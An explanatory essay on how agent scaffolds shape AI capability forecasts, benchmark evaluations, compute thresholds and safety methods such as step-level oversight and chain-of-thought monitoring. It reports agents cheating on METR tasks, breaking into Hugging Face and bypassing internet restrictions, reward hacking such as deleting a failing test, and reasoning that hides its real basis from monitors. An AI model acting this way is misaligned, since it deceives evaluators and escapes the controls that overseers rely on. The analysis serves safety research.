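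There are few newer estimates for scaffolds. Eli and Joel, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to estimate how the gain grows over time and concluded that there was too little data. Gundlach and colleagues repeat the LATS figure, and their own data don't cover enough time to show whether scaffolds have improved. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* applies compute-equivalent gain to training algorithms instead.

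Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a newer estimate for AI software as a whole. It guesses that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. Better training data may account for much of this. The figure concerns training, and the published estimates behind it don't fully capture post-training, let alone scaffolds.

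### The overhang argument

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that neglecting agents could be dangerous. Companies were spending billions on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agent design mattered a lot, a small investment later could suddenly make AI much more capable. Working on agents early would use up the easy improvements while models were still weak, so progress would be slower later, when it mattered more.

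Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back about half a day later, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. He also guessed that an extra day for technical safety work will be worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful. Losing one day now and gaining half a day later, at double the value, comes out even:

$$-1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 0$$

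If 0.9 days were returned, there would be a net gain of 0.8 days at today's value, but if only 0.2 were returned, there would be a net loss of 0.6. Christiano thought this argument alone left it unclear whether the overall effect was a gain or a loss. He leaned towards agent work partly because he also thought agents built from understandable steps were safer.

A commenter on the post expected "more end-to-end reinforcement learning on complicated environments" and doubted that future systems would visibly split tasks into simple steps. If the commenter is right, early work on scaffolds gives back little time later, because training would have made those scaffolds unnecessary.

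A similar disagreement came up over Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft using detailed prompts and several hand-built components. One person expected that, for many tasks, someone would build a clumsy but workable scaffold before anyone trained a model to do the job well, since training is expensive. Another suspected that people built such scaffolds mainly because they couldn't train the model themselves, and that OpenAI would just use reinforcement learning and a much simpler scaffold. Both could be right if outsiders get a task to work first and the developer later gets it to work better.

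Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made post-release gains a large part of his forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He listed "unhobbling" as a driver of progress alongside more compute and more efficient algorithms. Unhobbling means removing whatever keeps a model from using abilities it already has. It includes scaffolds, tools and longer context windows, but also reinforcement learning from human feedback. Grouping these together makes sense for a forecast of total progress, but it doesn't separate improvements by who can make them. Any programmer can write a scaffold, while generally only the developer can retrain a closed model.

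### Scaffold work against waiting for the next model

METR (2024) compared the two kinds of gain shortly before Aschenbrenner's essay. On a mixed set of fairly easy agent tasks, OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 added 26 percentage points, about as much as the change from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own attempts to improve the agents with better prompts, better tools and more computation at run time added less.

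In 2025, people argued online about what this experience showed. One side said that METR doesn't specialize in building coding agents, and that the existence of products like Cursor and Claude Code suggests that scaffolding is useful. Someone on the other side replied that METR had worked hard on scaffolds for its own tasks and had beaten many commercial ones, yet gained less than it would have by waiting six months for better post-training. They also pointed out that companies advertise SWE-bench scores when they release models, but not for Cursor or Claude Code. They were less sure about more open-ended projects, where a much better scaffold might help more than waiting six months.

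Later evidence on coding mostly supports the second side. For example, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no advantage for those two products over METR's own scaffolds. Mature coding scaffolds also usually differ by only five points, which equals about two months of model progress at the 2025 pace in *mini-swe-agent*'s bare loop.

Older models could gain more from scaffolding after release. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites a public scaffold in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified, over nine points more than its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored in *mini-swe-agent*. So there was an overhang, and a good scaffold gave people an early look at later performance. The overhang didn't last long, because Claude Opus 4.5 had passed that score in *mini-swe-agent*'s bare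 loop by November 2025.

Stronger models may leave less for a scaffold to add. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) offers the hypothesis that "Post-training ate the harness," meaning that training already teaches a model to search for the next thing to try, recover from failed steps and decide when to stop. The paper reports that, for strong agents on machine-learning work, adding hand-designed structure to a plain coding agent brought poor and often negative returns. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) similarly suggests that stronger models may increasingly build useful procedures themselves.

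Large gains are still possible when the usual scaffold leaves out something important, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier reasoning on ARC-AGI-3 or a web-search tool on Evo-Bench. These gains are hard to forecast from a trend because they depend on someone noticing what is missing.

The larger surprise since 2023 was probably how much post-training could improve existing base models. A forecaster who considered only better prompts and scaffolds for DeepSeek's base model would have missed most of the improvement that reinforcement learning produced in R1-Zero.

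### What a time horizon includes

METR's time-horizon charts are among the best-known forecasts of agent progress. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran agents on the same tasks and fitted a logistic curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance that an agent completes a task of length $t$ is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

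where $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$, the chance is one half. The agent consists of a model and a scaffold, but the chart plots its horizon against the model's release date. An improvement that someone makes to the scaffold a year later doesn't appear unless METR tests the old model again.

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A scaffold that multiplies the horizon by $k$ is worth $\log_2 k$ doubling times, so at that rate a scaffold that doubles the horizon would save about seven months of waiting for better models. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's update of January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, so the same scaffold would now save about three months. METR later corrected recent models' values down by up to 20%.

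If a better scaffold multiplies every model's time horizon by the same factor, it raises the trend line but doesn't make it steeper. In Kwa and colleagues' simple extrapolation, models reach month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031. Doubling every model's horizon would bring these dates forward by seven months, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the forecast. Scaffolds would change the slope only if they kept improving, or if newer models benefited more from them.

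In May 2026, METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a new scaffold raised a leading model's horizon from 16 to 32 hours, METR's chart probably couldn't show the gain clearly. The treatment of cheating can matter even more, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A forecast with two kinds of scaffold

Pimpale and colleagues included scaffolds in their forecast more explicitly. They first predicted a leading model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of answers, from its release date $x$. They then predicted its benchmark score $y$ from the rating $z$:

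$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The scaffold affects which scores these equations are fitted to, though it isn't a variable in them. For the low-elicitation forecast, the team used only results from its own simple scaffold, which had two command shells and a file editor and allowed 50 messages. For the high-elicitation forecast, it added the best results from public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple scaffold, compared with 62.2% on the leaderboard.

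| Benchmark | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation | 90% expected, low | 90% expected, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of scaffold data moves the expected date of reaching 90% by 22 months. The gap on Cybench is much smaller, and the team thinks this is because people had put less effort into scaffolds for it. A small gap between two scaffolds can therefore mean either that there is little left to gain or that people have put little effort into improving them.

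The low forecast was much too low. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in a bare loop two months before the forecast date, already 23 points above that forecast. The high forecast was probably somewhat too high, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77.9% around the same time in OpenAI's own run. The forecasts for simple and good scaffolds were 33 points apart, but these two results are about one point apart. They come from different models, so they don't measure the difference between scaffolds exactly.

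The likely explanation is that newer models had learned to do much of what older ones needed a scaffold for. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast left out the growing use of computation at run time, and they had warned that models trained to reason at length might progress faster than forecast. Their 50-message limit may also have held models back more than *mini-swe-agent* did.

### Jumps, copies and compute

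If scaffolds drive progress, a model can become more capable at any time after its release, so forecasters would have to watch published scaffolds as closely as new models and retest old models from time to time. If training drives progress, most jumps should come with new models, and old models should improve little after release. Coding has recently looked more like the second case, but ARC-AGI-3 shows that scaffolds can still make a released model more capable.

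Scaffolds also spread more easily because they are mostly code and text, which a small group can copy without a data centre. Gundlach and colleagues note that the scaffolding behind Claude Code leaked by accident in March 2026. Such a leak matters more if the scaffold works well with other models, since a scaffold that closely fits one company's model is less useful to someone who doesn't have that model.

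Trained capabilities spread too, though with a delay. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4. If better software cuts the compute needed tenfold a year, matching GPT-4 two years later would cost $500,000. At the ends of Epoch AI's interval, twofold and fiftyfold a year, it would cost $12.5 million or $20,000. But some improvements help more at larger scale, so a small group copying the leaders' methods would gain less from them. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times more compute.

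More compute helps whether progress comes from training or scaffolding, but it is used at different times. If training drives progress, most of the extra compute goes into making the next model, so a chip shortage delays new capabilities. A scaffold like LATS needs extra compute every time someone runs a task. If one attempt costs $1, a search that uses 80 times as much compute costs $80. That is cheap for someone who wants to do one dangerous thing once, but a million such tasks would cost $80 million. A small group might therefore be able to demonstrate a capability long before it could afford to use it widely.

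### What thresholds and pauses miss

Some proposals for AI regulation apply special rules to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. As an invented example, suppose the threshold is $10^{26}$ operations and a developer trains a model with $3 \times 10^{25}$. A scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 would make it perform, on some tasks, like a model trained with $1.5 \times 10^{26}$. The special rules still wouldn't apply, because the scaffold adds no training compute. But the gain might be limited to a few tasks, so counting the scaffolded model as over the threshold could overstate its general ability.

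Davidson and colleagues still see a use for such thresholds. Few organisations can afford a very large training run, so those runs are comparatively easy to find. They recommend adding rules for deployment and later improvements. They also suggest a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before a model reaches the dangerous level. If scaffolds could at most double a model's time horizon, a developer worried about eight-hour tasks would act when the model reached four hours.

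A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also watch how people use it and restrict access if a new scaffold makes it dangerous. It can't do this with open-weight models, which people can download, or with stolen ones. Eli and Joel therefore want risk assessments for such models to include the improvements people will make later.

Pauses in training have the same gap. After its agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra*, it held back its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations.

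These steps were meant to make the companies' own work safer, not to freeze capability, but they show that a pause limited to training would still allow scaffolds to improve. Meta-Harness can try about 60 scaffolds in a few hours, so two weeks is plenty of time for an automated search on an existing model. Customers can also keep improving their own scaffolds.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. In September 2026, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the company said it would pause other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Without tool use, OpenAI's engineers can't test new agent scaffolds on those models, so this pause covers much of the work that a pause on training alone would allow. Outside developers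 can still build better scaffolds for open-weight models or other companies' models.

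## Which scaffold should an evaluator use?

The right scaffold for an evaluation depends on what the score is for. To compare models, an evaluator should run them all in the same scaffold, so that differences between the scores come from the models. To predict how an agent will do at work, it makes more sense to test the scaffold that people use. To find out the most a model could do, the evaluator should try several scaffolds and take the best result.

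These three rules can pick three different winners. Suppose three models get these invented scores:

| Model | Common bare loop | Developer's own product | Scaffold with heavy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 72% | 74% |
| B | 64% | 78% | 76% |
| C | 60% | 68% | 85% |

Model A scores highest in the common loop, and B is the best finished product. C comes last in the first two columns but has the highest score in the table. A company buying a ready-made agent should choose B, while a government concerned about misuse should worry most about C.

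### Comparing models in a common scaffold

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025), a newsletter post giving its authors' own views, recommends a standard scaffold such as *mini-swe-agent* for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the limits of current capability. It warns that adapting the scaffold to each model can turn into tuning the scaffold to the benchmark. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* follows the first recommendation and runs every model in Terminus 2, which provides a command line and no special tools.

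A common scaffold treats all models alike, but it may not suit them equally well. The best-known example is CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Its maintainers, who also run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, tested all models in a scaffold of their own called CORE-Agent. In late 2025, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code. They checked his results over three days and published these scores in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*:

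| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |

The newer Opus scored nine points lower than its predecessor with CORE-Agent but 36 points higher with Claude Code. The maintainers weren't sure why. They suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, might hinder stronger ones.

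Carlini had also found mistakes in the grading. The maintainers had run each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a range based on those runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Other questions were ambiguous, and the grader accepted only one reading. The maintainers checked Opus 4.5's answers to eight affected tasks and marked them correct. They also removed a task whose dataset was no longer online. These changes raised the score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%, with only two failures. The scaffold therefore accounts for the rise from 42% to 78%, and better grading accounts for the rest.

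The maintainers declared the benchmark solved when the score reached 95%. They then opened a private set of test papers, as they had planned to do once an agent passed 80%. The grading errors had been hard to notice when they built the benchmark because the best agents then scored only about 20% and rarely got far enough to trigger them.

A follow-up makes it harder to say which scaffold was better. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts, then built a corrected version of the benchmark with 39 tasks. On this version, Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in CORE-Agent and 89.7% in Claude Code, a gap of three tasks. Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent and 92.3% in Claude Code. But GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% in CORE-Agent and 94.9% in Codex.

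An evaluator who used only CORE-Agent would conclude that GPT-5.4 was about half as good as Opus 4.6, but in their developers' own scaffolds, the two models' scores differ by one task. This may be because GPT-5.4 read its answer from an image of a figure in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs, according to the logs, compared with 1% in Codex, where it usually worked from the program's output. When agents turned to an image after abandoning the paper's code, they were right only about half the time.

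Even when a model scores the same in two scaffolds, its results on individual tasks can differ. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and a third scaffold, OpenCode, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. A common scaffold is still the best starting point for comparing models, but a large gap is worth checking in a different scaffold before attributing it to the model.

### A scaffold that leaves nothing to the model

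A common scaffold can also make models look more alike than they are. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) re-examined ComtradeBench, where an agent must download trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit a clean set. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, while a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

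The scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed the duplicates and submitted the result, so the models had almost nothing to decide. The scorer checked only the form of a submission and never compared the records with the true ones, so invented records got the same score as the correct ones.

The team then let the model make these decisions and scored the submitted records against the true ones, using a measure that penalises both missing and wrong records. Eight models now scored from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. All the models stayed tied when only the scorer changed, because the scaffold still made the decisions. Changing only the scaffold produced differences, but the old scorer graded them wrongly.

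The zeros may exaggerate how badly the weakest models decide. In the new setup, a model has to write out the entire cleaned dataset itself, and a small model can fail at that even if it handles every error sensibly. Still, a benchmark meant to measure a decision has to leave that decision to the model. ComtradeBench's old scores might still help predict how a product with the same scaffold would behave, provided someone fixed the scorer.

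### Looking for the most a model can do

METR's November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a good example of elicitation in practice. METR used its own default scaffold and estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then looked for reasons the estimate might be much too low.

One possible reason was a lack of tokens. METR allowed 32 million per attempt, its highest budget until then, partly because its scaffold used more tokens per action with this model. The model improved little after the first 5 million tokens. METR also tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold and a simple loop with automatic compaction. Both seemed to do worse, and the estimated horizon with Codex was below an hour, although METR couldn't run exactly the same tasks.

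METR's staff also read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model. Some failed because the task instructions were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent didn't have. Leaving out seven such tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. As METR admits, this procedure biases the estimate upwards, because nobody checked the successful runs for tasks that were too easy.

Taking the best of several results has a similar bias. METR calculated the time horizon of an imaginary agent that matches the best real agent on every task, and got about 10 hours, far longer than any real agent's. The imaginary agent gets credit whenever any real agent was lucky on a task, and some of its successes may come from cheating. An evaluator can avoid much of this bias by choosing the best scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

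The best score an evaluator gets is a lower bound on what the model could do on the same tasks, since someone may build a better scaffold later. METR, however, treats its estimates as rough upper bounds on real-world capability. It has found that agents usually do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks, and cites agents that solved hour-long programming tasks but made catastrophic errors in stocking a vending machine. Both can be true, but METR's view is based on experience with earlier agents and might not hold for later ones.

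### What published evaluations leave out

Most published evaluations involve much less checking. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to extract information from 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, programming and other fields. The model had access to the full text of 4,766 of them. They compared the best model in each paper with the strongest one publicly available when the tests ran, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Across the 12,668 papers they could score, the median gap was 10.45 points, larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

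This gap reflects the choice of model and doesn't measure the effect of scaffolds. It also depends on when the tests took place, which most papers don't state, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed 180 days before publication. In the 746 scored papers that give a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may be unusually careful, but the typical gap could well be smaller than the headline figure.

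The audit's findings on disclosure are more relevant to elicitation. Of 524 full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 111 state whether it was on. Yet about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general. Someone who reads that "AI fails at diagnosis" may be unable to find out whether the model had tools or time to reason. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, the UK AI Security Institute has a similar concern, and treats any single benchmark result as a snapshot and looks at the trend across models and elicitation methods.

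### Disclosure cards

Zhang and colleagues, whose grid of three models and three scaffolds appeared earlier, propose that every agent benchmark score should come with a "Harness Card". It has seven parts, and they fill it in for the most elaborate scaffold in their own experiment:

| Part | What to disclose | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, limits on steps and time | Docker containers, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
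| Tools | List of tools, their formats and error messages | Only relevant tools, structured errors |
| Context | Size limit, summaries, retrieval | 32,000 tokens, older steps summarised, search returns five of them |
| Scheduling | Loop, retries, stopping rule | Three attempts, can go back up to three checkpoints |
| Observability | Which records the scaffold keeps | Full logs, last ten checkpoints |
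| Verification | How the scaffold checks the work | Self-checks, output validation, detection of anomalies |
| Governance | Permissions and human approval | List of permitted tools |

A card lets readers see that two scores came from different scaffolds, but not how much the scaffolds affected the scores. To measure that effect, Zhang and colleagues want evaluators to test at least two models in each of two scaffolds, with everything else fixed.

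Some leaderboards already disclose part of the evaluation setup. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* lists the scaffold, its version and the reasoning effort beside each model. Its two top entries for GPT-6 Astra differ in both reasoning effort and Codex version, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning effort.

Even a complete card can miss something important, because Zhang and colleagues' seven parts have no field for the hosting provider or the connection to the model. The Epoch AI post reports that MiniMax found a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between two ways of connecting to its model. In the post's own tests, one provider never received the reasoning setting, so its results were the same at low, medium and high effort.

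Cost is a common objection to testing several scaffolds, but it is mainly a problem for long tasks. Zhang and colleagues' grid cost only $216, because each attempt had at most 50 steps. One run of CORE-Bench in Claude Code cost $87 with Opus 4.5 and $332 with Opus 4.1, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Testing two models in two scaffolds on 100 day-long tasks would cost about $296,000, at the $740 per rollout estimated earlier. Evaluators could run the second scaffold on only a few long tasks, but they would then detect only large differences.

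Disclosure also doesn't prevent tuning to the test. A developer could try 20 scaffolds on a benchmark and publish an accurate card for the best one, but the score would still overstate performance on new tasks. Zhang and colleagues leave this problem open. Reporting how many scaffolds the developer tried would help, as would a private set of tasks like CORE-Bench's.

The hardest objection is that developers may have better scaffolds than outside evaluators. When METR asked OpenAI about this during its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI said it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR didn't verify this independently, and its conclusions assume it is true.

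### When a safety decision depends on the score

The choice of scaffold matters most when a score decides whether a developer needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), for example, describes tracking and forecasting autonomous programming ability as an important part of the company's Preparedness Framework.

Suppose a rule required extra protection for any model with a time horizon above two hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have needed it if tested in METR's scaffold, but not if tested in Codex, the developer's own product. In the invented table at the start of this section, only model C would exceed a limit of 80%, and only in the third scaffold.

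A model that fails at a dangerous task in several scaffolds may still succeed in another, and one success is enough to show that it has the capability. Evidence for safety therefore has to include how hard the evaluator tried to get the model to succeed. A developer also has mixed incentives, because a high score helps sell a model and a low one may let the company release it sooner. It could use an excellent scaffold for advertising and a mediocre one for safety tests. A simple safeguard would be to require that safety tests include the best scaffold the developer uses for any published result on similar tasks.

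METR allowed for uncertainty with a wide margin. Counting cheating as success and removing the faulty tasks would have raised the measured horizon to about 5 hours 15 minutes. METR also projected OpenAI's progress six months ahead under pessimistic assumptions, which gave 13 hours 25 minutes, and concluded that most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours. It judged even a 20-hour horizon too short for the two dangers it was considering, a tenfold acceleration of AI research and agents that survive on their own outside human control. A better scaffold would have had to increase the measured horizon more than sevenfold to reach 20 hours.

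This margin shrinks as models improve. Once a model is close to the limit, a scaffold that adds a few points can change the decision, so the evaluator has to test more scaffolds just when the tasks have become longest and most expensive.

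## Do safety methods built for scaffolded agents carry over to trained agents?

Evaluations estimate how dangerous an agent could be, but developers also need ways to catch and stop bad behaviour while the agent is working. Around 2023, several researchers hoped scaffolds would make this fairly easy. Agents at that time were ordinary language models that a program called repeatedly, and each call passed plain text to the next.

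### The case for agents with readable parts

Christiano's 2023 post argued that scaffolded agents have safety advantages, alongside its argument about overhang. Each model call solves a task people understand, and the calls exchange messages people can read. The model proposes steps that a person would rate highly given the goal, so he expected even the models of 2023 to avoid sub-plans people would find unacceptable. A good scaffold also lets an agent reach a given level of ability with a weaker model, which he thought less likely to deceive its developers. He thought agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared.

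Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini develop a similar argument in more detail in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. Their language agents combine a model with files of sentences that serve as beliefs, goals and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents each have a written backstory. The software stores each resident's observations as text, and the model picks out the important ones and writes a plan for the next day. One resident starts a day with the goal of running in a local election and spends it asking neighbours for votes, and anyone can open his file to see why.

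They compare language agents with older reinforcement learning agents. Researchers tried to teach one agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red brick over instead. Another agent, trained to open chests in a world with many chests and few keys, kept collecting keys for their own sake in a world with many keys. Developers can simply tell a language agent to stack the bricks or open the chests, and its plan shows how it has understood the instruction.

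To estimate the benefit, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from Joseph Carlsmith's probability that humanity loses control of artificial general intelligence, if someone builds it:

$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.10$$

The factors are the chances that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems then seek power, that this permanently disempowers humanity, and that the result is an existential catastrophe. If language agents cut the first and third factors tenfold and halve the second, the total falls 200-fold to 0.0005. If they only halve the first and third and cut the second by a quarter, it falls about fivefold to 0.019. The paper's overall estimate is a roughly tenfold reduction. These results follow directly from the assumed cuts, which already include a guess that developers will mostly deploy language agents.

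Readable goals also help whoever gives an agent its orders. The philosopher Yum objected that alignment could make AI more useful to malicious people. Kirk-Giannini replied that the paper's claim covers only catastrophes in which people lose control of AI.

A related argument from 2023 concerns the source of an agent's goal-directed behaviour. If the scaffold contains a stated goal and prompts the model for a plan, people can read and change the goal. If the behaviour comes from training that selects for success, the model's actual goals may be unknown. Combining the two is also risky, because a model with goals from training might misreport them in the plans that the scaffold asks for. On this view, developers should fine-tune models to give honest and helpful individual answers, and avoid training them on large outcomes in the world. By the same reasoning, they should avoid long automated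 searches for the best scaffold on one fixed set of tasks, which is close to what Meta-Harness does.

### What happened to the prediction

The commenter who expected more end-to-end reinforcement learning also thought the resulting systems would be hard to audit or align. In reply, Christiano guessed that end-to-end optimisation would make "at most marginal differences in efficacy". He expected a growing gap between a model's immediate answers and those it gives after reasoning or using tools. He also thought models trained end to end would still use human tools and write reasoning steps that at least looked comprehensible.

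The commenter correctly predicted where the field would go, and Christiano's guess about marginal differences was wrong. Reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate of the software agent that Golubev and colleagues trained, and R1-Zero gained even more. But today's trained agents still closely resemble the ones Christiano described. They write out their reasoning, work in an ordinary shell and keep notes in files.

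His hope about reward hacking has held up worst. METR detected so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that it couldn't produce a robust estimate of the model's time horizon. Sol was given its tasks in plain English, so the cheating also counts against Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's claim that giving goals in natural language "effectively eliminates" worries about misspecified rewards. A model may understand an instruction and still not follow it, particularly if training rewarded something slightly different.

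Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini foresaw that money would flow to reinforcement learning if language agents underperformed, and they suggested limiting reinforcement learning to narrow modules inside a readable architecture. Nemotron-Cascade does roughly this by training a model for one stage of a fixed workflow. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggested keeping a model like GPT-4 and improving its memory and tools instead. OpenAI and Moonshot did the opposite and trained newer models on whole tasks.

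### Judging steps instead of outcomes

Process supervision means rewarding a model for good steps rather than a good result. In the version Christiano defended, an overseer rates each action without waiting for its consequences, possibly with help from other AI systems. If $J$ is the overseer's rating and $R$ the outcome reward, then the reward for step $t$ is

$$r_t = J(c(s_t), a_t) \quad \text{instead of} \quad r_t = R(\text{final result}).$$

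Suppose an agent has to repair a program with one failing test, and it considers deleting the test. An overseer who sees the command would rate it badly, but an automated grader that checks only whether any test still fails would give it the highest score. Training on that score would make the agent more likely to delete the test next time.

Christiano wanted to use reasoning and decomposition to improve a model's answers, then use ratings of this kind to train the model to produce the improved answers directly. He expected this to be more competitive than pure imitation, but saw a good chance that it still wouldn't be competitive enough, in which case developers would have to find a prudent way of using outcomes.

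An overseer who rates each step can reward only what they recognise as good. In AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, live commentators thought the program's 37th move in one game was a mistake, but it proved pivotal. If they had been rating each move, they would have trained the program not to play it. Outcome rewards can teach a model things its overseers don't know, which appeals to developers but also makes the resulting behaviour harder to check.

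A developer can combine an outcome reward with a penalty for bad steps. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 10% of the time and a cheating one 90%, and the overseer catches cheating with probability $q$ and subtracts a penalty $\lambda$. Honesty has the higher expected reward only if

$$0.1 > 0.9 - \lambda q, \quad \text{or} \quad \lambda q > 0.8.$$

In an example with invented figures, an overseer who catches half the cheating needs a penalty of more than 1.6, which is larger than the reward for success. Training with a penalty that large still favours cheating that the overseer misses.

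Reviewing steps while the agent works doesn't require anyone to train on the ratings. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose having an older model grade each plan for danger and block the agent if the plan fails. In a note to the published version, they suggest running, for example, ten instances of the model and acting only if all ten recommend the same plan. Both checks can work with a trained agent, since its actions still pass through a scaffold. But ten instances of one model have the same weights, so they may make the same mistakes. If each independently made a dangerous mistake 10% of the time, all ten would almost never make it together, but the extra nine don't help when the same prompt leads every instance to the same mistake.

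### Reading the agent's reasoning

A monitor can rely on an agent's reasoning only if the text is legible, meaning that someone can follow it, and faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the action. Training can damage either property.

In their case for language agents, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give two reasons to expect faithful text. First, they assume that nobody tells the model its outputs drive an agent and that it has no information about the agent's architecture, so it has no incentive to give misleading answers. Second, the model's weights stay fixed during use, so it could carry out a long-term scheme only by writing it into the agent's memory, where people could read it.

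One critic doubted both parts of this claim. The critic argued that a prompt listing ideas already tried and why each failed makes it almost obvious that a loop is running. A model also wouldn't need to store a secret plan if it could work out the same plan each time from the same context. Another commenter on the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper noted that Christiano had worried about attacks on the base model in earlier work on a similar scheme and proposed resource-intensive defences. The commenter saw no comparable discussion for language agents.

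End-to-end training undermines the assumption more than either objection does. A model that has made thousands of attempts inside a scaffold has had ample opportunity to learn how its outputs affect later steps, which is much of what the training is meant to teach.

Models can also reason unfaithfully without agentic training. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for an answer that the prompt had hinted at, without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini weren't much concerned, partly because they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4 and partly because a language agent wouldn't receive biased prompts. The second reason doesn't hold for an agent that reads web pages and emails, because its developer doesn't write those.

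How much a monitor can catch depends on how much a model can work out without writing it down. People on Christiano's thread disagreed about this. One argued that transformers can't reliably combine two remembered facts without writing out the steps, and that larger models weren't much better. Another replied that models answer most questions correctly when they have to give the answer first, so only problems at the edge of their ability need visible reasoning. Despite the disagreement, the two views together suggest that a monitor is most likely to catch schemes that are hard for the model to work out, and that fewer schemes will be hard as models improve.

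*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) calls readable reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. A monitor can spot an intention to misbehave before the agent acts, but it will miss some cases, and further training could make the reasoning less informative. The paper recommends that developers consider this when deciding how to train a model.

The obvious precaution is to avoid rewarding or punishing a model's reasoning, because a model penalised for writing down a bad plan may learn to leave out the plan and keep the behaviour. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders don't see GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought during training. It also said that Astra's monitorability had fallen, so the precaution evidently isn't enough on its own.

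DeepSeek neither rewarded nor punished the quality of R1-Zero's reasoning, but the reasoning still became hard to read. This can happen because reinforcement learning makes every part of a successful attempt more likely, including any odd wording that came before the right answer.

Outsiders also have to rely on the developer for access to much of what a trained agent writes. ARC Prize, for example, couldn't read Astra's private reasoning even in its own tests. By contrast, anyone running the Smallville experiment could read its files.

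### Do safety scores survive a change of scaffold?

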